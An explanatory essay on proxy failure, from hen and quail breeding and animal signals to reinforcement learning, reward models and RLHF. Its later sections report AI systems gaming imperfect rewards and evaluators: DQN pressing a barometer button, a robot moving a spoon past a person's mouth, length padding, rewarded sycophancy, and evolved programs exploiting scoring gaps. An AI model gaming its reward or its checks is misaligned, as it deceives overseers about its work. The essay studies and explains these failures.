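Suppose a hen with harmless neighbours lays 240 eggs a year, and a gene makes its carriers fiercer at the feeding trough. Each carrier lays 10 more eggs as a result, but causes each of her 11 cage-mates to lay 2 fewer.

| Carriers in a cage of 12 | Eggs per carrier | Eggs per non-carrier | Average for the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 240 | 240 |
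| 6 | 240 | 228 | 234 |
| 12 | 228 | – | 228 |

In the mixed cage, a breeder who picks the best layers will pick the carriers. If she keeps doing this until every hen carries the gene, each hen will gain 10 eggs from her own fierceness but lose 22 because of her neighbours' fierceness, so output per hen will be 12 eggs lower than if none carried the gene. A breeder who compares whole cages will choose the one without carriers.

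Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, give the general theory, which goes back to the geneticist Bruce Griffing. Each animal has two breeding values. Its direct breeding value, D, is the heritable effect of its genes on its own performance, and its social breeding value, S, is their effect on each group mate. In a group of n animals, the total effect of one animal's genes is

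T = D + (n − 1)S.

When group mates are unrelated, selecting the best individuals changes the population's average in the direction of

V_D + (n − 1)C_DS,

where V_D is the variance of D and C_DS is the covariance of D and S. If animals that do well themselves tend to harm their neighbours, C_DS is negative, and in a large enough group it can outweigh V_D. The average then falls as a result of selecting for a higher one. For the fierce gene, V_D is proportional to 10² = 100 and C_DS to 10 × (−2) = −20, so the expression is proportional to 100 − 11 × 20 = −120. Testing hens in single cages does not help. A hen's record then reflects only D, and choosing by D spreads the gene in the same way.

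Relatedness changes the result because an animal that harms its neighbours then tends to have harmful neighbours itself. If r is the relatedness of group mates, the direction of change becomes

rV_T + (1 − r)(V_D + (n − 1)C_DS),

where V_T is the variance of T and cannot be negative. For the fierce gene, V_T is proportional to 12² = 144, and the expression turns positive when r exceeds about 0.45. Selecting the best individual layers would therefore still lower output in cages of half-sisters (r = 0.25), but would raise it slightly in cages of full sisters (r = 0.5). Selecting whole cages raises output at any relatedness, though it works slowly if the cage-mates are unrelated, because cages filled at random differ little from one another.

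A breeder could instead watch the hens and reject those that peck. Ellen and colleagues cite an experiment in which this significantly reduced feather pecking within three generations. But watching birds takes a lot of time, and it misses part of the heritable variation, because a hen's risk of being pecked also depends on her own genes. The record of a whole cage includes the effects of both peckers and victims, and the breeder doesn't have to identify either.

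### Growth and deaths in quail

An experiment on Japanese quail avoids the main weakness of the hen comparison because the researchers ran its two lines in parallel. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, selected both lines for weight at 43 days, using the same statistical method, cages of 16 birds and the same amount of feed. In one line, all the birds in a cage had the same father, while in the other, no two did.

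Over 17 rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 g per round in the family cages. In the mixed cages it rose by 0.13 g per round, a gain indistinguishable from zero. In the family cages 6.6% of the birds died, compared with 8.5% in the mixed cages. The researchers counted a dead bird as weighing nothing, so part of the difference in weight reflects the difference in deaths.

Their estimates of the genetic variances show why housing mattered so much. V_D was 24.6, the variance of S was only 1.04, and C_DS was −1.2. The effect on any one neighbour was therefore small, but each bird had 15 neighbours, which makes V_T about 223, nine times V_D. If we treat the birds in family cages as half-siblings and the method as plain selection on individual weight, the formulas predict that weight will rise about eight times as fast in family cages as in mixed ones; the observed ratio was ten.

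An earlier experiment on the same quail population shows that selecting for growth alone can be harmful. According to *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, a rabbit study that reviews the quail work, one line was selected only on direct effects for 23 rounds. Its weight did not increase, and deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch (standard error 0.15). A second line, selected on estimates of both direct and social effects, gained 0.52 g per hatch (standard error 0.25). The feeding schedule restricted access to the trough, which probably made competition fiercer than with unlimited food.

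When breeders choose whole families, few families contribute to each new generation, so inbreeding increases and useful genes disappear by chance. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel therefore recommend keeping relatives together while still selecting individuals. They calculate that giving the group's performance 20% of the weight would achieve close to the best possible response, regardless of which animals share a cage.

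### Ornaments as proxies

Wild animals that choose their mates also select on visible traits, such as the colour of a male's feathers. Carotenoids colour many red, orange and yellow feathers and scales, and many biologists consider these pigments a reliable sign of a male's condition. The link holds only if a male in poor condition has no other way to look red.

John and colleagues report that some male fish make other red pigments, called pteridines, which may take fewer resources to produce. Some male birds have feathers whose microscopic structure makes the same amount of pigment look more vivid. Females cannot always tell the difference. Males of many species also prefer to display beside less attractive rivals, which improves their chances of mating without changing their colour.

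An easily made substitute pigment sometimes weakens the signal only temporarily. Suppose a male's redness equals his condition, which has a variance of 1, plus 2 units if he carries a gene for the substitute. As the gene spreads, the correlation between redness and condition first falls and then recovers.

| Males with the gene | Average redness | Correlation between redness and condition |
|---|---|---|
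| 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.00 |

Once every male has the gene, all are redder than their ancestors, but the reddest are again those in the best condition. John and colleagues call this inflation and compare it to rising school grades. Redness remains an unreliable sign of condition if new substitutes keep appearing, or if males with the substitute stop putting carotenoids into their feathers, because their redness then no longer depends on condition.

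A preference for a trait can also spread when the trait doesn't indicate good health. Fisher proposed an explanation that biologists now call runaway selection. If some females happen to prefer long tails, their offspring tend to inherit genes for long tails from their fathers and genes for the preference from their mothers, so the two sets of genes end up in the same animals. When enough females have the preference, long-tailed males get more matings and spread both sets. The preference then becomes more common, which further increases the mating advantage of a long tail. The process stops when longer tails reduce males' survival by as much as they increase their matings.

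### What keeps some signals honest

Some signals, which biologists call index signals, are hard to fake because the quality they indicate produces them. A deep roar would be one if only a large animal could produce it. According to the metabolic version of the carotenoid theory, bright red coloring in birds is similar, because a bird can produce it only when its metabolism works well.

According to what biologists call the handicap principle, a signal can also stay reliable because it harms the males that produce it, but the harm must be greater for males of low quality. Suppose each extra centimetre of tail brings any male 2% more matings, and reduces the survival of a strong male by 1% and of a weak male by 3%. Strong males then leave more offspring if they grow longer tails and weak males leave fewer, so tail length distinguishes strong males from weak ones. If the reduction in survival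 were 1% for every male, all males would leave more offspring with longer tails, and tail length would carry no information about quality.

Selection also acts on the females. A female who chooses a sickly male because of his colour may leave fewer surviving offspring, so genes that make females harder to fool should spread. This process is slow, and it can only act on differences that females can perceive.

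Biologists disagree about how well these mechanisms work in general. John and colleagues describe one camp that assumes signals are reliable until proven otherwise, because natural selection would have eliminated unreliable ones. The ornithologist Richard Prum and others reject this assumption and think runaway selection may explain much of the diversity of animal ornaments. Two other critics, Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó, have called the handicap principle an "erroneous hypothesis". Part of the disagreement is about timing, since a theory of stable end states will predict honest signals even if many species are moving between states at any given moment.

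### Does selection always make a proxy worse?

John and colleagues think the examples of hens, feathers and exam marks all involve the same process. In their terms, a regulator, such as a government, a breeder or a population of peahens, pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents on a proxy. They argue that pressure towards proxy failure arises whenever two conditions hold.

- The proxy has consequences for the agents, through rewards or selection.
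- The system is complex enough that some causes of a high proxy are partly independent of the goal.

The opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared the plague paid people for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent for each tail instead. Residents could earn the money by killing rats, but also by cutting off the tails and letting the rats go, or by breeding them, as in the story of the cobras. After the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats into the city.

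A hen can lay more eggs by turning feed into eggs more efficiently or by taking feed from her neighbours. A breeder who selects hens on their individual egg records favours both traits.

John and colleagues state limits to their thesis. Inflation may absorb the pressure, the proxy may be too closely tied to the goal to diverge from it, or the regulator may be able to tolerate some error. They expect failures to be milder where the regulators are themselves under selection. For example, a company that rewards its staff for the wrong things may go bankrupt, and a peahen that chooses mates carelessly may leave few descendants. Beak trimming may have weakened this check on hen-breeding companies, because it spared their customers most of the losses. John and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that failure is more likely in more complex systems.

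These limits make the thesis hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any proxy's failure to the pressure and any success to a constraint that resisted it. Muir's group-selected hens show the problem. Selecting on a family's record of eggs and survival improved survival, output and resistance to heat together, even though that record is also an imperfect proxy for what a farmer wants. To test whether there was pressure in the other direction, researchers would need to measure it separately from the outcome, for example by counting the heritable ways a family could raise its record without serving the farmer.

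The journal published 20 commentaries with the paper, and some challenge its examples. One objection is that runaway selection is not a failure. Whether it is depends on what we take the female's goal to be. A long tail has failed as a proxy if her goal is healthy offspring, but it may still succeed if her goal is many grandchildren, because her sons by a long-tailed mate will be attractive too.

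The same objection applies to newborn opossums. An observer once counted 18 of them racing to their mother's pouch to compete for 13 teats. John and colleagues treat speed as the mother's proxy for quality, and the newborns' unusually strong forearms as overinvestment in the race. But a newborn also needs to reach a teat to survive. To show that the proxy fails, one would need evidence that the winners grow into less healthy adults than some of the losers would have. The critics suggest warning colours, among other traits, as a better example. A harmless insect that looks like a wasp gains protection without having to produce a sting, and birds that learn to ignore the pattern make it less useful to real wasps.

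Another objection is that rules of thumb also rely on proxies, but using them does not usually make them fail. A walker who judges distance by how hazy the hills look may be wrong on a clear day, but her reliance on haze does not make the hills clearer. The commentary suggests that such rules work because the interests of the two sides do not conflict. This explanation seems too narrow, since the jammed barometers had no interests. The walker's rule does not meet the first of John and colleagues' conditions, because her judgement has no consequences for the hills. The example therefore shows the limit of their thesis more than it contradicts it.

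### When neglecting the unmeasured does harm

Another argument for proxy failure relies on scarcity. It comes from the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and Neth disputes it in *Against Proxy Optimization*, borrowing the term "proxy failure" from John and colleagues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model describes the state of the world as a list of n features, such as yield and health. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and raising any of them uses up limited resources. The goal depends on all n features, but the proxy depends on only some.

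Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that when the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out is at its lowest possible value. If a feature outside the proxy were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without affecting the proxy. Using those resources on a feature inside the proxy would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

This does not show that the goal suffers, because the gain in the measured features might make up for the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition, called compactness, that was meant to complete the argument. It requires that, for any level of the goal, moving far enough in any direction either brings the goal below that level or exceeds the available resources.

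Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. An example with two features, x and y, shows why it is too weak. In the paper they are happiness and beauty, but they could be yield and health. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The goal is x + y, and the proxy is x alone.

| State | x | y | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
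| Maximum of the proxy | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| A good start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A poor start | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Compactness holds throughout. Maximising x lowers the goal from 6 to 4.25 when the start is good, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 when the start is poor, because y cannot fall below zero. So a breeder with an unproductive herd might gain even from selecting only on yield, while a breeder with a good all-round herd would lose.

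Compactness is too strong because it excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth replaces it with two conditions. Minimal balance means that every state that is best for the goal keeps at least one unmeasured feature above its minimum, so maximising the proxy always falls short of the best possible outcome. Actual balance means that some unmeasured feature is above its minimum now, and every state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one, so maximising the proxy leaves things worse than doing nothing. The poor start satisfies minimal balance but not actual balance.

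Both conditions seem reasonable for a herd, since no amount of milk would make up for cows with the lowest possible health. But the theorem describes only the end of the process, not how soon the goal begins to fall, and a breeder may stop long before the end. It also assumes that whoever raises the proxy can use every available trade-off, whereas a breeder can use only those for which the animals vary genetically. The goal can also fall for reasons other than scarcity. The fierce gene reduces total output in the cage without any feature reaching its minimum.

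### Competition for a proxy among people

Braganza applies the idea of selection on a proxy to institutions, where people copy practices such as a laboratory's methods or a firm's sales routine. Successful professors train more students and successful companies attract imitators, so practices that score well spread, as less rigorous research methods do in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

Unlike hens, people may care about the goal themselves. Economists have models of workers who divide their effort between what their employer rewards and what they think is right, but these models usually leave out the copying of practices, which Braganza's computer simulation adds. Competition would push practices all the way towards the proxy if the simulated people had no private motivation, but their wish to serve the goal can limit this shift.

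But it does not free them to do what they want. Suppose a biologist wants to repeat every experiment before publishing it. If her rivals don't repeat theirs, they will publish more papers and get the jobs, so she repeats only some of hers. Her rivals may be making the same compromise. Braganza calls this lock-in, a state in which competition undermines people's ability to pursue a goal they share. He suggests it as a reason why school tests and journal rankings survive even though many of the people who use them are dissatisfied with them.

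The simulation shows that these assumptions can produce lock-in, not that they explain any particular institution. Test scores may also survive because nobody has found a cheaper way to compare schools. But Braganza also argues, independently of the simulation, that nothing automatically keeps a social proxy accurate. A peahen with a bad preference leaves fewer descendants, whereas a ministry can go on ranking universities by a poor measure for decades because the harm falls on students and researchers.

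## When do learning algorithms mistake a correlated signal for a cause?

Breeders and ministries choose what to measure, but a learning algorithm often has to work out from data which signals matter. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. If the data don't show why a signal goes with high reward, the program may learn to produce the signal without producing whatever made it valuable.

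### The dog and the barometer

In the experiment by Ashton, a simulated dog in Scotland decides how to dress for a walk. At each step it can go out with a coat, go out without one, wait, or press a button on a barometer. The button makes the next reading high, whatever the air pressure. Waiting and pressing each cost 1 point, and the walk brings these rewards:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | 4 | −8 |
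| No coat | −8 | 8 |

The causal diagram is the one for the family's barometer, with an extra arrow from the button to the barometer. The weather depends on the pressure one period earlier. The dog sees the barometer and the current weather but not the pressure. The barometer shows the true pressure 90% of the time, and the weather follows the pressure 90% of the time.

In the first version of the task, the pressure in each period is equally likely to be high or low, regardless of what it was before. The chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after an ordinary high reading, but 0.5 after a forced one.

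| Reading | Choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| High, button not pressed | No coat | 5.12 |
| Low | Coat | 1.84 |
| High, button pressed | No coat | 0 |

The best strategy is to wait for a high reading and go out without a coat. This takes one wait on average, so it earns about 5.12 − 1 = 4.12. A dog that presses the button whenever the reading is low earns 5.12 half the time and −1 the other half, or 2.06 on average.

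Ashton trained two widely used algorithms on the task, ten times each. DQN (deep Q-network) learned to press the button in all ten runs and earned 2.05 on average. A2C (advantage actor-critic) learned to wait in all ten and earned 4.15. When Ashton let the dog see the pressure, DQN found the best strategy every time, so the task was not too difficult for it.

DQN estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation if the program acts as well as it can from then on. It keeps its experiences in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, including experiences from strategies it has since abandoned. This is off-policy learning, because the data come from strategies other than the one the program is learning about. A2C learns on-policy, using only data from the strategy it is currently following.

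Ashton hypothesizes that, because the replay memory doesn't record whether the dog had just pressed the button, DQN averages good walks after ordinary high readings with disappointing walks after forced ones. If 30% of the high readings in memory were forced, going out without a coat after a high reading appears to be worth 0.7 × 5.12 = 3.58. DQN values a press by the situation it leads to, and the task discounts rewards by 5% per step, so pressing at a low reading appears to be worth −1 + 0.95 × 3.58 = 2.40. That is more than the 1.84 for putting on a coat, although pressing and then going out actually earns −1. Pressing also appears better than waiting, because waiting may only bring another low reading.

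The calculation makes the hypothesis plausible but shows that the mistake depends on the data. If forced readings made up more than about 42% of the high readings in memory, putting on the coat would look better than pressing. Ashton didn't test the hypothesis separately, and the two algorithms also differ in ways other than their use of old data. He was surprised that A2C did so well and left open whether its success depends on this task.

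In a second version, the pressure stayed the same from one period to the next with probability 0.75. DQN still pressed the button at low readings in eight runs, and in the other two it pressed unless the barometer and the weather both looked good. It earned 0.87 on average, compared with 3.58 for A2C. The mistake reduces the reward more here because the pressure is usually still low after a press, so a dog that leaves without a coat gets rained on about two-thirds of the time.

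One objection is that Ashton gave the program too little information. If its description of the situation included the last action, a high reading after a press would count as a different situation from an ordinary high reading, and their rewards would no longer mix. Ashton accepts that this might solve the problem, but replies that real tasks almost always have hidden variables, whose effects may last so long that adding more history doesn't help. The dog needs only one more piece of information, but a designer who knows which piece to add already understands the causal diagram.

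### When a randomised average hides the best choice

A randomised experiment would show that pressing the button doesn't make walks sunnier, because walks after random presses would be no sunnier than average. But even a perfect randomised experiment can miss the best strategy if it measures only average results. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows this with an imaginary casino. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payout rates and tries to win as much as possible.

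A casino has two machines and knows that a gambler's choice between them depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. The machines can detect both conditions, and the casino sets the payouts so that gamblers do badly on the machine they are drawn to.

| Gambler | Chance of winning on the machine they are drawn to | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|
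| Sober | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | 20% | 40% |
| Average | 15% | 45% |

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors send gamblers to machines at random, find that each machine pays out 30% of the time, and approve them. Ordinary customers, who choose for themselves, win only 15% of the time on either machine. The machines look equally good in both sets of data, so gamblers can't learn from either how to do better. Yet a gambler who always plays the machine they are not drawn to will win 45% of the time.

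Drunkenness and blinking lights are confounders, since they affect both the choice of machine and the payout. The inspectors' average is correct, but it combines gamblers who landed on the machine they would have chosen with gamblers who landed on the other one. Bareinboim and colleagues recommend choosing the machine a that maximises

E[Y_{X=a} | X = x],

where Y is the payout and x is the machine the gambler was about to play. In words, this is the payout that gamblers drawn to machine x would get if they played machine a. Researchers can estimate it by asking gamblers which machine they are about to play and then randomising within each group. The gambler's inclination carries enough information about the hidden causes that nobody has to measure drunkenness or lights.

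To test the idea, Bareinboim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each. The standard method was Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible payout rates for each machine, draws one value from each range and plays the machine with the highest draw. A second version kept separate ranges for each inclination. A third also started with the data on customers who had chosen for themselves. The table shows regret, the expected wins lost compared with always playing the better machine.

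| Method | Regret in the first casino | Regret in a second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| With the player's inclination | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| With inclination and customer data | 0.9 | 4.7 |

In the first casino, the standard method loses about 0.15 wins per play and never improves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the method's regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of plays.

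The second casino shows that the problem doesn't require a tie. Customers who choose for themselves win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, but under random assignment machine 2 is slightly better, at 37.5% against 35%. Playing against one's inclination wins 45% of the time, which is better than choosing machine 1 based on the customer data or machine 2 based on the experiment.

Most of the improvement comes from recording one more variable, which a statistician could do without any causal theory. The theory helps the statistician choose that variable and reuse the customer data. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the same criterion to sequences of decisions with hidden confounders.

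Somebody designed the casino's payouts to exploit its customers, so it is less clear how often real problems look like this. Medicine may offer milder cases. Bareinboim and colleagues describe doctors who give an expensive drug mostly to wealthy patients, who eat well and would have recovered anyway. A randomised trial removes this bias from the estimate of the drug's average effect. If the trial also recorded what each doctor would have prescribed, researchers could see whether doctors tend to choose the drug for patients it helps or for patients it harms.

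### Copying an expert and learning from preferences

A program that learns by imitation can do worse when it has information about its last action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from camera images. If the images include the dashboard, the program can predict braking from the brake light, which comes on when the driver brakes. Its predictions on recorded drives are excellent, but when it controls the car, it doesn't start braking because the light stays off until it brakes.

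A record of the car's past movements causes a similar problem. A driver who is braking now is usually still braking a fraction of a second later, so a program can predict the driver's actions well by repeating the previous one. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that compared two programs of the same design in a realistic driving simulator.

| Input | Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
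|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and past positions | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Images only | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The program with more information predicted the recorded driving better but drove worse. Testing it on recordings could not reveal the problem, because the past actions in the recordings were still those of a human driver who chose them by looking at the road.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by letting the network act or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues demonstrated the method in simplified tasks with a deliberately added misleading input, and that the method needs access to the environment during training. Researchers are still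 working on the problem, and *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses records of where people look to guide the program towards the relevant parts of an image.

A program can also learn its goal from comparisons. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 52,326 pairs of simulated robot movements, each labeled to show which movement was better. They computed the labels from a known formula for the true reward, but did not give the model the formula. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

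| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost every recorded movement approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore rose as the signed distance from mouth to spoon fell, when it should have depended on the distance itself. The two are equal until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the signed distance keeps falling beyond that point. The robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and received a higher reward than feeding them would have given.

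The learned rewards also gave the failing robots higher scores than the successful ones, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain the failures. Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, greatly improved the result in the reaching task. A program that mistakes a correlate for a cause can also competently pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so a program may learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

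### How a reward model comes to favour length

Developers of language models use comparisons in much the same way. People read two answers to a question and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

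Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 65% of pairs. A reward model that could detect only which answer is longer would fit the data best by scoring the longer one ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62 points higher. A real reward model can detect much more, but length is much easier to detect than correctness, so the model may give some points for length that it should give for correctness.

People can prefer long answers for two reasons. First, thoroughness can make an answer both longer and better. Length then indicates quality without causing it, as a falling barometer indicates a storm. Choosing the longest of several honest answers may well be sensible, but training a language model to write longer answers may produce only padding. Second, people may prefer length itself, even when it adds nothing. Length then causes the preference, and a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly will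 still reward padding.

Both reasons predict a correlation between score and length, and *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong one across 4,000 answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Xu (2023) found that RLHF raised scores largely by making answers longer. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they got most of the improvement that RLHF usually brings. The improvements developers had measured were therefore weak evidence that their reward models had learned much about quality.

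More recent reward models can have the opposite fault, a bias against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of these models on school mathematics problems. They paired an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171, then expanded the correct answer to about 477 words. A reward model that judges correctness should choose the correct answer equally often at either length. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was long, but did no better than chance when it was of ordinary length. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

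All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, and they scored confident wrong answers above hesitant wrong ones. Training a language model on such scores rewards it for sounding sure, whether or not it is right.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, h, before it computes the score. For length, they averaged h over verbose answers and over concise ones, then divided the difference between the averages by its magnitude to get a direction p. They then replaced h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the part of h that lies along p. The method worked for length, expressions of doubt and the order of the answers. It worked poorly for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless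 of the truth) and for a preference for the writing style of particular language models, probably because those biases are hard to separate from real signs of quality.

### Training reward models on causes

Since 2025, several groups have used causal diagrams to design the training itself. The simplest approach is to name an incidental feature and penalise any dependence of the score on it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) does this for features such as length. Ideally, changing only an answer's length would not change its score, but nobody can halve an answer's length without changing something else. The method therefore requires only that scores be statistically independent of length, which is a weaker condition.

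According to the paper, this condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, suppose half the questions are about mathematics and half are casual, and half the answers to each kind are long. For mathematics questions, a reward model adds a point for a long answer and subtracts one for a short answer, and it does the reverse for casual questions. Overall, scores are independent of length, but switching any answer between long and short changes its score by two points.

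The condition can also remove something valuable. If thorough answers are longer and better, a good score should correlate with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes another correction for length, acknowledges as a limitation that people's preferences may not be independent of length, since users often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method for training reward models without naming the incidental features. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse. The reward model trains on each original paired with its rewrite, with the better version labelled as preferred. Changing one quality at a time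 approximates an intervention on a single cause.

A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the reward model could still learn to favour length. Crome therefore matches each pair of answers with an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. Neither an accurate recipe nor an inaccurate one answers a question about tax, so any difference in their scores must come from features that shouldn't count, such as length.

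The table compares Crome with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The figures are the percentage of pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for which the model prefers the right answer. One version reads both answers together, and the other scores each separately.

| Category | RRM, together | Crome, together | RRM, separately | Crome, separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
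| Chat | 97.1 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Difficult chat | 71.1 | 72.3 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Safety | 74.7 | 87.1 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Reasoning | 87.3 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| Average | 82.5 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

Crome made large gains in safety, but the version that scores answers separately got worse at chat. Srivastava and colleagues also used Crome to pick the best of several answers, and had GPT-4 compare its picks with those of an ordinary reward model choosing from the same number of answers. With four answers to choose from, Crome won 28% of comparisons and lost 14%. With 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. Ties were rarer with 32 answers, but Crome won about two thirds of the decided comparisons in both cases, so its advantage held but did not grow as the number of answers rose to 32.

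Srivastava and colleagues support the method with a theorem that rests on strict assumptions: every feature is either present or absent, each rewrite changes exactly one cause of quality, and no incidental feature depends on a cause of quality. The last assumption conflicts with their reason for using unrelated questions, which is that improving an answer can also change its length, so the theorem doesn't cover the case that the ties are meant to handle. The method also relies on the language model to identify correctly what makes an answer good, and an error there would enter the training data as a cause. With a smaller language model as the adviser, the method still outperformed RRM (85.2% against 82.5% on average), which suggests that it doesn't require the strongest available adviser.

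In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a good answer reveals what the question was. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the question from the answer alone, using four answers to each question. Features the four answers share probably come from the question, while differences in style should average out. A large reconstruction error suggests that an answer is off topic.

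One method of training a reward model adds k(s_preferred − s_rejected) to the difference between the model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers, where k is a positive constant and s is lower for an answer that reveals the question better. If the preferred answer reveals the question better, the added term is negative, and the model has to widen the gap between its own scores to compensate. If the preferred answer reveals the question less well, the term is positive and the model learns less from the pair. With the larger of two base models, this method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%.

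In a separate test, the decoder ranked the original answer above a stylistic rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but it did no better than chance at telling the answers people preferred from those they rejected. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder adds information that the human labels lack. It also means that staying on the subject is a poor guide to which of two ordinary answers is better.

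The method assumes that incidental features are independent of the question. This is doubtful, since every language model may give long answers to questions about code, and a feature that all four answers share won't average out. Safety questions cause a more visible problem. The question is harder to infer from a refusal to help with something dangerous than from a harmful answer, so the method would penalize the refusal. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the term off when the preferred answer's error exceeds the other's by more than a set threshold. This repair is reasonable, but it is needed because an answer can be good for reasons the diagram leaves out.

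In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to identify the causes without artificial answers. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal summary of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only the first. A penalty discourages the first part from storing more information than the score requires. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training changes that part until the predictions fail.

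A test of CausalRM used training data with a planted false clue. The phrase "Sure, here is the response:" came before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. An ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with training on clean data. CausalRM lost 1.7 points, and InfoRM, an earlier method with a similar penalty but no split, lost 4.0.

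It is less clear that CausalRM has found causes. Both parts learn from the same labels, which don't show whether a feature caused a preference or merely accompanied it. The second predictor makes this worse in one respect, because it pushes anything that predicts preferences out of the non-causal part. If length predicts preferences, it is likely to end up in the part that determines the score. The penalty on stored information may explain much of the success with the planted phrase, as InfoRM's result suggests. To separate causes from correlates in general, a method needs something beyond passive observation, such as Crome's rewrites or the expert queries of de Haan and colleagues.

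Yang and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models, a harder test than ranking existing answers. In mathematics, where they could check the final answers, a language model trained with CausalRM got 74.0% right, compared with 67.8% for one trained with an ordinary reward model and 66.9% before RLHF. With InfoRM, accuracy fell to 48.0%, even though InfoRM had ranked pairs of answers almost as well as the ordinary reward model (66.1% against 67.9%). As with the feeding robot, accuracy on existing examples did little to predict what would happen once a program trained on the score.

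## What happens when strong automated search meets an imperfect evaluator?

The feeding robot earned a high score by moving past the person's mouth because its learned reward was wrong beyond that point. Hand-written evaluators have gaps too. A program that tries thousands of candidates and keeps the best scorers is likely to find some of these gaps, and exploiting one is often easier than doing the task.

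### Cases from digital evolution

Researchers in digital evolution run the selection loop on simulated creatures or computer programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of results that surprised the experimenters. The table shows three of them.

| What the researchers intended | What they scored | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
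| Creatures that jump high | How far the block that started lowest got from the ground | Tall poles with a heavy top, which toppled over and swung their foot into the air |
| A repaired program that sorts numbers | Whether the numbers in the output were in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Software that stops a landing aircraft quickly and smoothly | Mechanical stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot in a simulation | Braking forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero |

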